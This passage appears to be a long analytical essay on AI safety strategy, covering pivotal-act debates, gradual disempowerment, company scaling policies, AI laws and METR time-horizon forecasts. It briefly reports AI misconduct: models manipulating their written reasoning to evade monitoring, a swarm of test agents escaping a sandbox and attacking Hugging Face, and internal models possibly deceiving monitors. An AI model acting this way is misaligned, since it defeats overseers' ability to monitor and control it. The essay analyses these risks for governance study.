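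This is evidence that people who define success as an end state can learn from experience. MIRI had already changed course once before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but dropped that plan around 2003. A clear goal may even have helped in 2020, because MIRI could judge its research by whether it would succeed in time as well as by whether it was interesting.

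In a note to the announcement of MIRI's new strategy, one member disagreed with it, arguing that research was still the organisation's greater strength. This person expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by seeking regulation. A commenter feared that MIRI would discourage people from technical work without influencing politicians. If they are right, MIRI's mistake was to leave its old strategy, which is the opposite of what the critics argue.

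### The stories or the expected takeoff

All three cases involved pictures of success, but they also involved many people who expected, or later said they had expected, an abrupt takeoff. That belief could produce the same errors on its own. In an abrupt takeoff, laws would arrive too late and developers would learn little about strong systems from weak ones, so anyone who expects one has good reason to put technical research ahead of policy.

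People who describe a good ending but expect gradual change are a useful comparison. Ammann's path consists mostly of agreements and shared defences, and regulation is central to one of the narratives by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Describing success evidently doesn't make people overlook governments. But these examples date from 2022 or later, so their authors may have learned from earlier mistakes.

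Expectations about takeoff don't fully explain strategy either. MIRI turned to policy without announcing that it now expected a gentler takeoff. In a passage Grace quotes, Yudkowsky objected to relying on restraint on the grounds that computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He argued that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, so an agreement among the leaders would only buy time. This forecast about how technology spreads could be true even in a slow takeoff, and it discourages policy work as much as expecting a fast one does.

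The stories may still have made an abrupt takeoff seem more natural than it was. Karnofsky said he gave his nearcast a faster takeoff than he expected because it was easier to picture. Others may have made the same simplification without noticing, and then based their plans on it. This is probably the critics' best argument, but Karnofsky's remark is weak evidence for it. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already expected a single decisive moment would naturally have told stories about one.

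### How the Research Assistant story has fared

A story can also mislead by being wrong about what happens. Of Dai's five, the Research Assistant story has come closest to happening, at least in its early stages. MIRI, the organization most associated with the Sovereign Singleton, no longer expects alignment research to succeed in time. Nobody has used an AI to perform a pivotal act. The world's powers haven't reached the agreement that the Interim story depends on. Today's competing assistants somewhat resemble the Corrigible Contender, but they don't yet compete for influence over the whole future.

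In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports the figures behind the claim. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher, which would need much less direction, by March 2028.

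OpenAI made these measurements of its own product, and it chose the definition of an intern that it says it has met. The figure of 3.1 measures effort, though Kahn describes it as research output. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. If it were worth a tenth as much, the agents would add about 31 percent to what the humans produce. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. Agents also failed the outside tests mentioned earlier.

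Even if the figures are accurate and the agents are as good as OpenAI hopes, the Research Assistant story still depends on them improving safety quickly enough. Suppose that, at the old pace, safety researchers need six years to learn how to control a dangerous kind of system, and developers are four years from building it. If AI assistants triple the speed of both, the safety work takes two years, but the dangerous system arrives in 16 months and still comes first. Assistants change the order only if they speed up safety research more than capability research, or if developers wait. In this example, tripling the speed of only the capability work would be much worse than having no assistants.

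OpenAI's published figures, as Kahn reports them, don't show how the agents' work divides between safety and capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave reasons to worry about the balance in an essay published alongside the figures. He wrote that companies are losing one of their main ways of checking whether a model is following its users' intentions, which is to read the reasoning it writes while it works. Advanced models can manipulate that text, and some can complete complicated tasks without writing any. He also thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI acknowledged that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

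Pachocki's answer was partly to slow down and partly to build smarter models, since the strongest argument he saw for training them quickly was the need for defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular, but it isn't entirely, because a company could use each model to make the next one safer and wait whenever the safety work fell behind. The waiting would then matter as much as the models' help. Dai's version required only a little waiting because the project started with a lead and widened it. When many companies automate the same kind of work, their AI assistants may speed all of them up without giving any of them a longer lead.

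Two of Dai's ratings also look optimistic. He thought that a Research Assistant would need little autonomy and that making it safe would be fairly easy. OpenAI is trying to build research agents that need less direction. In July 2026, a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents were being tested, not helping with alignment research, but the attack is a reason to doubt that more independent research agents will be easy to control.

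The Research Assistant story has therefore been a good prediction of what companies would build, but nobody yet knows whether it leads to success. Companies also helped make the prediction come true. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building a research intern and then worked towards it, only months after saying that it did not work backwards from hypothetical end states. Neither the intern nor the automated researcher planned for 2028 is an end state. But a dated target influences what a company builds, so it seems that people can work in incremental steps and still be guided by where they want to be in two years.

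## What the scenarios left out about governance

Dai's table of success stories has two rows about governance, one on strong global coordination and one on controlled access. Only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes strong global coordination, while every story except the Corrigible Contender assumes controlled access. Somebody would have to bring about and then maintain each of these conditions, and a "yes" or "no" leaves out nearly all of that work.

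In the Interim story, for example, the world's powers agree to limit AI while researchers look for a safe design. The single "yes" for coordination can't express:

- who decides where the limit lies and when to lift it
- who checks that nobody is cheating, and what the inspectors may look at
- how the parties revise the rules once better algorithms make the old limit too generous
- what keeps a country or company in the agreement when a rival pulls ahead
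- what happens if the research succeeds and the safe system has a malicious or foolish owner

Dai's row on human-safety reliance comes close to the last question, though a seven-row table is too small to set out a system of government. One reader asked whether a success story should cover who deploys the AI and how. Another found it confusing that each story was named after its AI, because "Sovereign Singleton" could mean either the AI or everything that has to go right around it. In *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a forum user asked which pathways civilisation might take to survive, and found that Dai had mostly described the form of the AI.

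More detailed scenarios had the same gap. When Hobbhahn and colleagues described a future in which alignment turns out to be easy, a reader asked what would happen if bad actors built the first aligned system, or if well-meaning people built it and didn't know what to do next. The group replied that the criticism was fair, but that covering every problem would have made the post much longer. In a separate discussion of pivotal acts, one participant feared that researchers might miraculously solve alignment but leave the political problem, perhaps the easier one, unsolved because nobody was working on it. The same person doubted that a small government such as Singapore's could protect a successful project, since many larger governments would want to seize the AI and the team.

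### The dispute over pivotal acts

The political problem is hardest to avoid in the Pivotal Tool story, where one project uses its AI to stop all the others. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised an argument for doing this that he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. According to this argument, the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for instance with drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse charges.

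Critch accepted the premises, except that he would have said "the world", not "the group", lets the other projects continue. Somebody would still have to stop those projects, but it need not be the group that built the first AGI, so the conclusion no longer follows. He expected a laboratory to develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. The laboratory could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

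He also argued that the intention can do harm in the years before the act, even if nobody ever carries it out. A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty, and those who leave will tell competitors about the plan. The competitors will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the laboratory does get a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can shut it down. Critch did want humanity to have some means of shutting down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers holding it.

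In the discussion under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch added that a pivotal act can't happen in isolation, since nobody can build a project capable of it without first causing fear and panic. A commenter replied that it wasn't enough to show that such intentions cause problems, because the strategic question was what aiming for the act would do overall. Another reader saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a project with less of one needs more of the other. The extreme cases were somebody who could build a perfectly aligned, all-powerful AI in a basement without political support, and somebody who already ruled the world and so needed no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both abilities.

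In a second post, Critch proposed a pivotal process, a change of the same size that many actors bring about piecemeal. His example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a distributed network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. Critch didn't claim that humanity would manage such a process, but he thought it would be safer than a pivotal act because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier in some ways, because nobody would keep alarming people or have to recruit developers who think like villains.

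Yudkowsky had argued that no weak pivotal act exists. An AI that can prevent every other AGI project must be powerful, so it can't be made safe by keeping it weak. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Critch agreed about the power required and saw that as a reason not to give the job to a single actor. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the immune system's emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had used the example "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague, and that nobody could judge whether it was milder until Critch filled in the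 details.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed pivotal processes as one more option but objected to making pivotal acts taboo. He thought something fairly local and discrete would probably be necessary, though possibly gentler than burning GPUs. A project might run very fast software copies of its best thinkers to watch the world's AGI projects and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen. He feared that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many actors and steps, and that such plans would move as slowly as a committee. He also distinguished between reducing the harm one does directly and reducing harm overall. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may increase the danger to the world even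 if it makes its own conduct safer.

Another participant replied that thinking in terms of acts also narrows the options. It excludes, for instance, a measure with an 80 percent chance of making another 20 percent of developers take safety seriously each year. Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process saves the future, if it is saved, at 2 to 5 percent. His opponent gave the same range for planned pivotal acts.

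Much of this disagreement depends on how well people expect things to go otherwise. Suppose that humanity has a chance a of coming through safely if no laboratory plans a pivotal act. If one does, suppose that the extra fear and haste ruin a fifth of the futures that would have gone well, and that the act rescues a tenth of those that would have gone badly. The plan then changes the chance of success by

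0.1(1 − a) − 0.2a,

which is positive only if a is below one third. Somebody who starts at 5 percent gains 8.5 percentage points from the plan, and somebody who starts at 80 percent loses 14. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about everything Critch said and still disagree about the policy. Bensinger would not have liked the comparison, since he denied that a pivotal act was a desperate gamble. He compared it to the one key that fits a particular lock.

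Critch's point about intentions still holds after these replies. Bensinger mainly defended the freedom to discuss pivotal acts, and researchers can discuss them without any laboratory preparing one. But avoiding the intention to carry out a pivotal act doesn't prevent a race. Critch was relieved in 2022 that no successful laboratory seemed to be planning one, but the companies have raced anyway.

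Yudkowsky's questions also still apply, because a country that refuses to join faces the same emitters whether one institution or twenty installed them. But they don't show that a process is as bad as a single act, because in a process a government can accept the security improvements and refuse the emitters, and everyone can see how the first stage went before agreeing to the second.

A pivotal act also needs follow-up. The essay *We should think about the pivotal act again* argues that the idea focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. If somebody burned or modified every GPU, other people could build new ones. Anyone who wanted the effect to last would have to keep stopping them, and would face every question that Dai's table leaves out.

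### Harms that no single actor causes

Critch and Yudkowsky both worried that some project would build an unsafe AGI, but others could in principle identify such a project and stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe with no such culprit. Nora Ammann, whose path of AI-assisted bargains also assumed gradual progress, co-wrote the paper.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states serve people's interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people, which probably matters more but is harder to notice because it has always been true. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and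 soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to listen less to their citizens.

AI could remove this dependence without disobeying anyone. A company that lets AI make hiring and investment decisions does better than one that requires close human oversight, so its competitors copy it or fail. Wages fall as a share of income, and consumers' influence falls with them. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. They also adopt AI in the civil service, the courts and the security forces, partly because rival states do. Elections may continue, but officials no longer need the public's cooperation, and an automated police force won't refuse an order to break up a protest.

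In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, they may only move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income, it repairs the economic loss, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Influence between institutions can also be harmful, as when tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. These are good reasons not to assume that institutions will correct one another, though they don't show that correction must fail.

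*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An accumulative one begins with smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. In the paper's illustrative scenario, AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated news has destroyed trust. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too distrusted to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

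Her scenario still ends with a recognisable disaster, while gradual disempowerment may never have one. But in both, the people who did the damage were mostly pursuing ordinary aims. Testing a model before release won't reveal what millions of employers will do with it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and concludes that much of the work of managing it falls downstream, to those who oversee how society adopts AI and who look after people's economic needs.

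Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that complexity is a reason for better monitoring, with early warnings and critical thresholds. She leaves others to set those thresholds. This is a serious gap, because without them the people tracking the harms can tell that things are getting worse but not when somebody should step in.

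Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society moving towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas historically people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance at length and explain why it might weaken. But Jedlička is right that resistance might also succeed, or start a conflict. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before any superintelligence exists. Critch describes a small case of this in his argument about frightened competitors.

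Gradual disempowerment is a problem for people who define success as an end state. In Dai's Corrigible Contender story, every person could have an AI that accepts correction, and humanity could still lose its influence through millions of sensible decisions to delegate. A pivotal act against unsafe AGI wouldn't affect the obedient systems already in use in offices and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues say aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

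Katzke and Bullock could reply that existential security already excludes an inescapable dystopia, but they would still need a way to tell that one was approaching. A hazard rate applies only to a catastrophe that has a date, and nobody can date such a dystopia without first choosing a measure of human influence and a level that counts as too low.

The process view has the same problem in another form, because a process can drift. Suppose that labour's share of income starts at 60 percent and loses 3 percent of its value every year, which is a fall of less than two percentage points in the first year. Officials who compare each year with the last, as Lindblom's branch method encourages, may never see a change large enough to act on, yet after 50 years the share is about 13 percent. If they had agreed at the start to act once the share fell below 30 percent, they would have acted in the 23rd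 year. Such a minimum is a modest description of an acceptable world, so people who rely on a continuing process seem to need at least a little of the end-state view. They also have to set the minimum high enough that people still have the power to enforce it when the share falls that far.

### How institutions have adapted so far

Supporters of the process view expect laws and institutions to adapt as AI improves. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, provides the clearest test of whether a company will keep to a limit it set itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's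 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, outside review of them and a published roadmap of safety goals, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

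In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that laboratories' safety commitments were worth nothing. That goes too far, since outsiders can check what a company publishes about its risks. But competition undermined this commitment, an effect that Dai's table had no way to show. In Grace's game, a side that holds back while its rival builds does worse than one that builds too, unless catastrophe is almost certain. A company that promises to hold back whatever its rivals do will therefore be under pressure to break the promise just when it matters. Companies can resist that pressure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when both paused some of their training without waiting for rivals to do the same.

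Anthropic has been willing to revise its rules. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of its policy lists nine versions since September 2023, including four from the four and a half months after the February rewrite. A change in April strengthened outside checks by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The process view recommends frequent revision, but revision also let the company remove its most demanding promise. When the people who revise a rule are also the people it restrains, someone else needs a say in which changes count as improvements.

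Legislatures can make a rule binding, so that a company can't drop it because a competitor has caught up. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. But the Commission might not use that power against a company whose models European businesses depend on.

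These laws already affect what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California act and the EU's code of practice. According to GovAI, companies' own frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules. Lawmakers could therefore start from practices that had already been tried, which is consistent with Lindblom's approach to policymaking. But if a law only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the company can still weaken the framework.

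OpenAI now wants more binding rules. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified safety assessors and another to regulate AI auditors. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities.

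That is some evidence that institutions can learn, though OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer law to pledges, because a requirement that binds every leading laboratory lets each slow down without falling behind the others. Lehane would exempt smaller developers and doesn't want safety law to become a policy on open models. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread beyond the leading companies, and the rules might do little about them once that happens.

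Two voluntary measures followed in the same month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised to do the same. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. An accord among competitors is more likely to hold than a single company's pledge, because each company has less reason to fear that restraint will lose it business. But if one of them leaves, the rest face the problem that Anthropic described in February.

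| Measure | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Can a company abandon it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, with its trust's approval | Yes |
| SB 53 | California | State authorities | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The EU | European Commission | No |
| White House accord | The government and the companies | Outside auditors | Yes |
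| Embedded evaluators | Each company | The evaluators | Yes |

Embedded evaluators could see problems long before an outside regulator does, so they are well suited to checking a company's work. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can warn the company, but unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the company still decides whether to continue.

All five measures are mainly about what developers do with their models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Kasirzadeh warns that when separate bodies handle separate kinds of risk, harms can build up in the gaps between them, and gradual disempowerment falls into such a gap. Statistical offices and tax authorities already measure some of what matters, such as labour's share of income and where governments get their revenue. Somebody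 would have to include those figures in AI policy and set a level at which governments must act.

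## What the scenarios left out about timing

A threshold at which governments must act is useful only if they can act before things get much worse. Dai's table has no row for time, so it leaves out the order in which people must meet its conditions, the deadline for meeting them, and how long the conditions must last.

The Interim story includes an agreement to limit AI. If somebody would otherwise build a dangerous system in four years, and the safety research will take 15, the agreement must be in force by year four and remain so until year 15. If governments need five years to negotiate it and set up inspections, it comes a year too late. If it starts in year four but lasts only five years, it postpones the danger to year nine, six years before the research is ready. The cell for global coordination contains the same "yes" in every case. Greenblatt's most cooperative plan allows about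 ten years for safety work, while Barnett and Scher's Halt could last decades, and governments would probably need very different treaties for the two.

The Pivotal Tool story requires a large lead, but the table doesn't give its length. If its rivals are six months behind, a project has about six months to check that its machine is safe, choose a pivotal act and carry it out, and it must secure the machine against theft before any of that. The forum post *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?* also asks how long the first AI capable of a pivotal act would depend on human infrastructure. The length of that period matters a great deal because people could still cut off the AI's power during it.

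The lack of dates is a limit of Dai's table more than a mistake in it, because he was comparing research aims rather than drawing up a schedule. Anyone who turns one of the stories into a plan has to add them.

### Continuous, gradual and predictable

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI based its case for iterative deployment on the premise that we live in a "continuous world". One MIRI member replied that year, in the institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, that OpenAI never explained what it meant by "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous if new results fall on the trend people would have extrapolated from earlier ones. Progress is gradual if it is slow enough for people and institutions to adapt, and predictable if people can tell beforehand what will happen and roughly when.

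A process often has some of these properties without the others. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes grow on trend, and a biologist can predict how many there will be by evening, but the patient may die before the doctors find the right drug. A scheduled demolition is predictable but not continuous. Languages change gradually, but nobody knows what English will sound like in 300 years.

OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expected the transformation to start within a few years. The MIRI author took this to mean centuries of change in a few years, the opposite of slow and gradual, and added that being able to predict such a change would not make it any safer. This reading goes slightly beyond OpenAI's statement, because OpenAI said only when the transformation would start, not how long it would take. If the rest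 took a century, OpenAI could fairly call it gradual. Without a duration, nobody can tell from the statement whether institutions would have time to adapt.

The MIRI author also doubted that extending present trends could produce so much change, since it would probably need some new process such as recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has now provided some evidence on this by examining Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research.

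Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would therefore have guessed too low. Progress will look continuous again if forecasters fit a new, steeper line to the latest results, so whether it counts as continuous depends partly on when they drew the line. The estimate is fairly weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

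The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's corresponding figure rose to 1.9 because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump.

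Dai's row on controlled access doesn't show when people start using the AI. A developer's staff use a model before any customer does, and during that time it could deceive the people monitoring it or help build its successor while outsiders still know nothing about it. A risk assessment that starts at release would miss this period.

### When a technology is still easy to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when a British royal commission studied the motor car in the early twentieth century, dust from untarred roads seemed to be its worst effect.

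Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could still correct after discovering a mistake, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Supporters of the process view recommend something similar for AI.

The advice works only if people discover the harm before the technology becomes too hard to change. They may have years if the technology is a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, since the developer can alter or withdraw it at any time. They have no time after release if it is a model whose weights the developer has published. A company that has replaced half its staff with AI falls in between. It could hire people again, but they might have lost their skills or found other work.

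Faster progress probably makes the dilemma worse. A careful study of how a model affects schools or hospitals still takes a year or more, and by the time it appears, people may have replaced the model. AI could shorten some of this work, for example by searching millions of records for signs of harm, but it can't make the effects show up sooner.

The dilemma is no easier for people who plan for an end state. If they design an AI Leviathan early, they must decide its powers when they know least about what it will do. If they wait, someone else may first build a system that nobody can remove. A pause keeps the technology easy to change for longer, but people learn less about the effects of systems that nobody is running.

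### Eighteen months in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, described the law's requirement for annual independent audits as the first in the United States. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, which gives developers time to prepare.

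The audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the company has complied, may see unredacted documents, and must have no financial interest in the company.

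About 18 months separate the signing from the start of the audits. One way to judge that delay is to compare it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is likely to complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 131 days for models since 2023, a little over four months, and every six to seven months over the whole series since 2019. If it doubles every D months, it grows over t months by a factor of

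2^(t/D).

The horizon grows about 23-fold in 18 months if it doubles every four months, and about sixfold if it doubles every seven. An agent that could manage 16-hour tasks when Pritzker signed the law would, by the first audits, manage tasks of about nine working weeks in the faster case and a little over two in the slower one.

Other parts of the law work at other speeds:

| Interval in the Illinois law | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
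|---|---|---|---|
| Between reports to the state on risks from internal use | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Between a company's reviews of its framework | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| From signing to the start of audits | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| From signing to the state's first report on the law | 30 months | 181-fold | 20-fold |

Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the horizon barely changes in that time. Revising the law itself is the slowest part. The state agency has until January 2029 to deliver its first report and recommend any amendments, which legislators would then have to debate and pass. Legislators could act sooner, but the law doesn't require anyone to give them recommendations before then.

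The Act does deal with risk before release, but through separate duties. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so developers must publish a report on a new model only when they release it. For models in internal use, the largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would learn about such risks later than officials do.

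### How far to trust the doubling time

A 23-fold increase in task horizon shows only how much the technology may change while an institution prepares. It doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous, and an auditor may not have to do 23 times as much work. The comparison also depends on a measure made for a narrower purpose.

METR has human experts do more than a hundred software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to predict how often each agent succeeds at tasks of a given length in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them. The human experts know little about the project beforehand, so they resemble new employees more than experienced ones. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders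 of magnitude. Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, because too few of them are beyond the best models.

This warning affects the levels more than the rate of growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for uncertainty in the human times, including those from failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. That is reassuring, although a 10 percent change in the doubling time would still turn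 the 23-fold growth into anything from 17-fold to 32-fold. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remains untested.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the years when models crossed this easier range may not reliably predict how fast they will improve on tasks lasting weeks.

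METR published newer results from tests of public models on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

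In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that extrapolating from METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He relies largely on OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

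As a rough check using these figures, if the typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, curves of the kind METR uses put the 50 percent horizon at a little under one hour in March and about 2.4 hours in October. The October figure is far below 16 hours, as Naam says, but the growth since March implies a doubling time of about five months, between the two rates for METR's tasks. Extending the curves well beyond the data suggests that the horizon at 80 percent reliability grew by only about a third in those seven months, which agrees with Naam's complaint that the most reliable performance has improved much more slowly than the forecasts imply. Someone who needs AI to be dependable might reasonably use a longer doubling time than someone worried about an attacker who can try many times.

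### Europe's postponement

The European Union has allowed itself even more time. Under its AI Act, the duties for many high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in late July, days before they were due. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products such as medical devices and toys has until 2 August 2028.

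During the first of these delays, which is 16 months, METR's horizon would grow 16-fold at the faster rate and about fivefold at the slower one. But a hiring tool doesn't become riskier in proportion to the length of the software tasks that the best agents can complete, and the EU didn't postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which cover the systems closest to METR's tests. The postponement is better evidence about how quickly institutions can prepare than about catastrophic risk.

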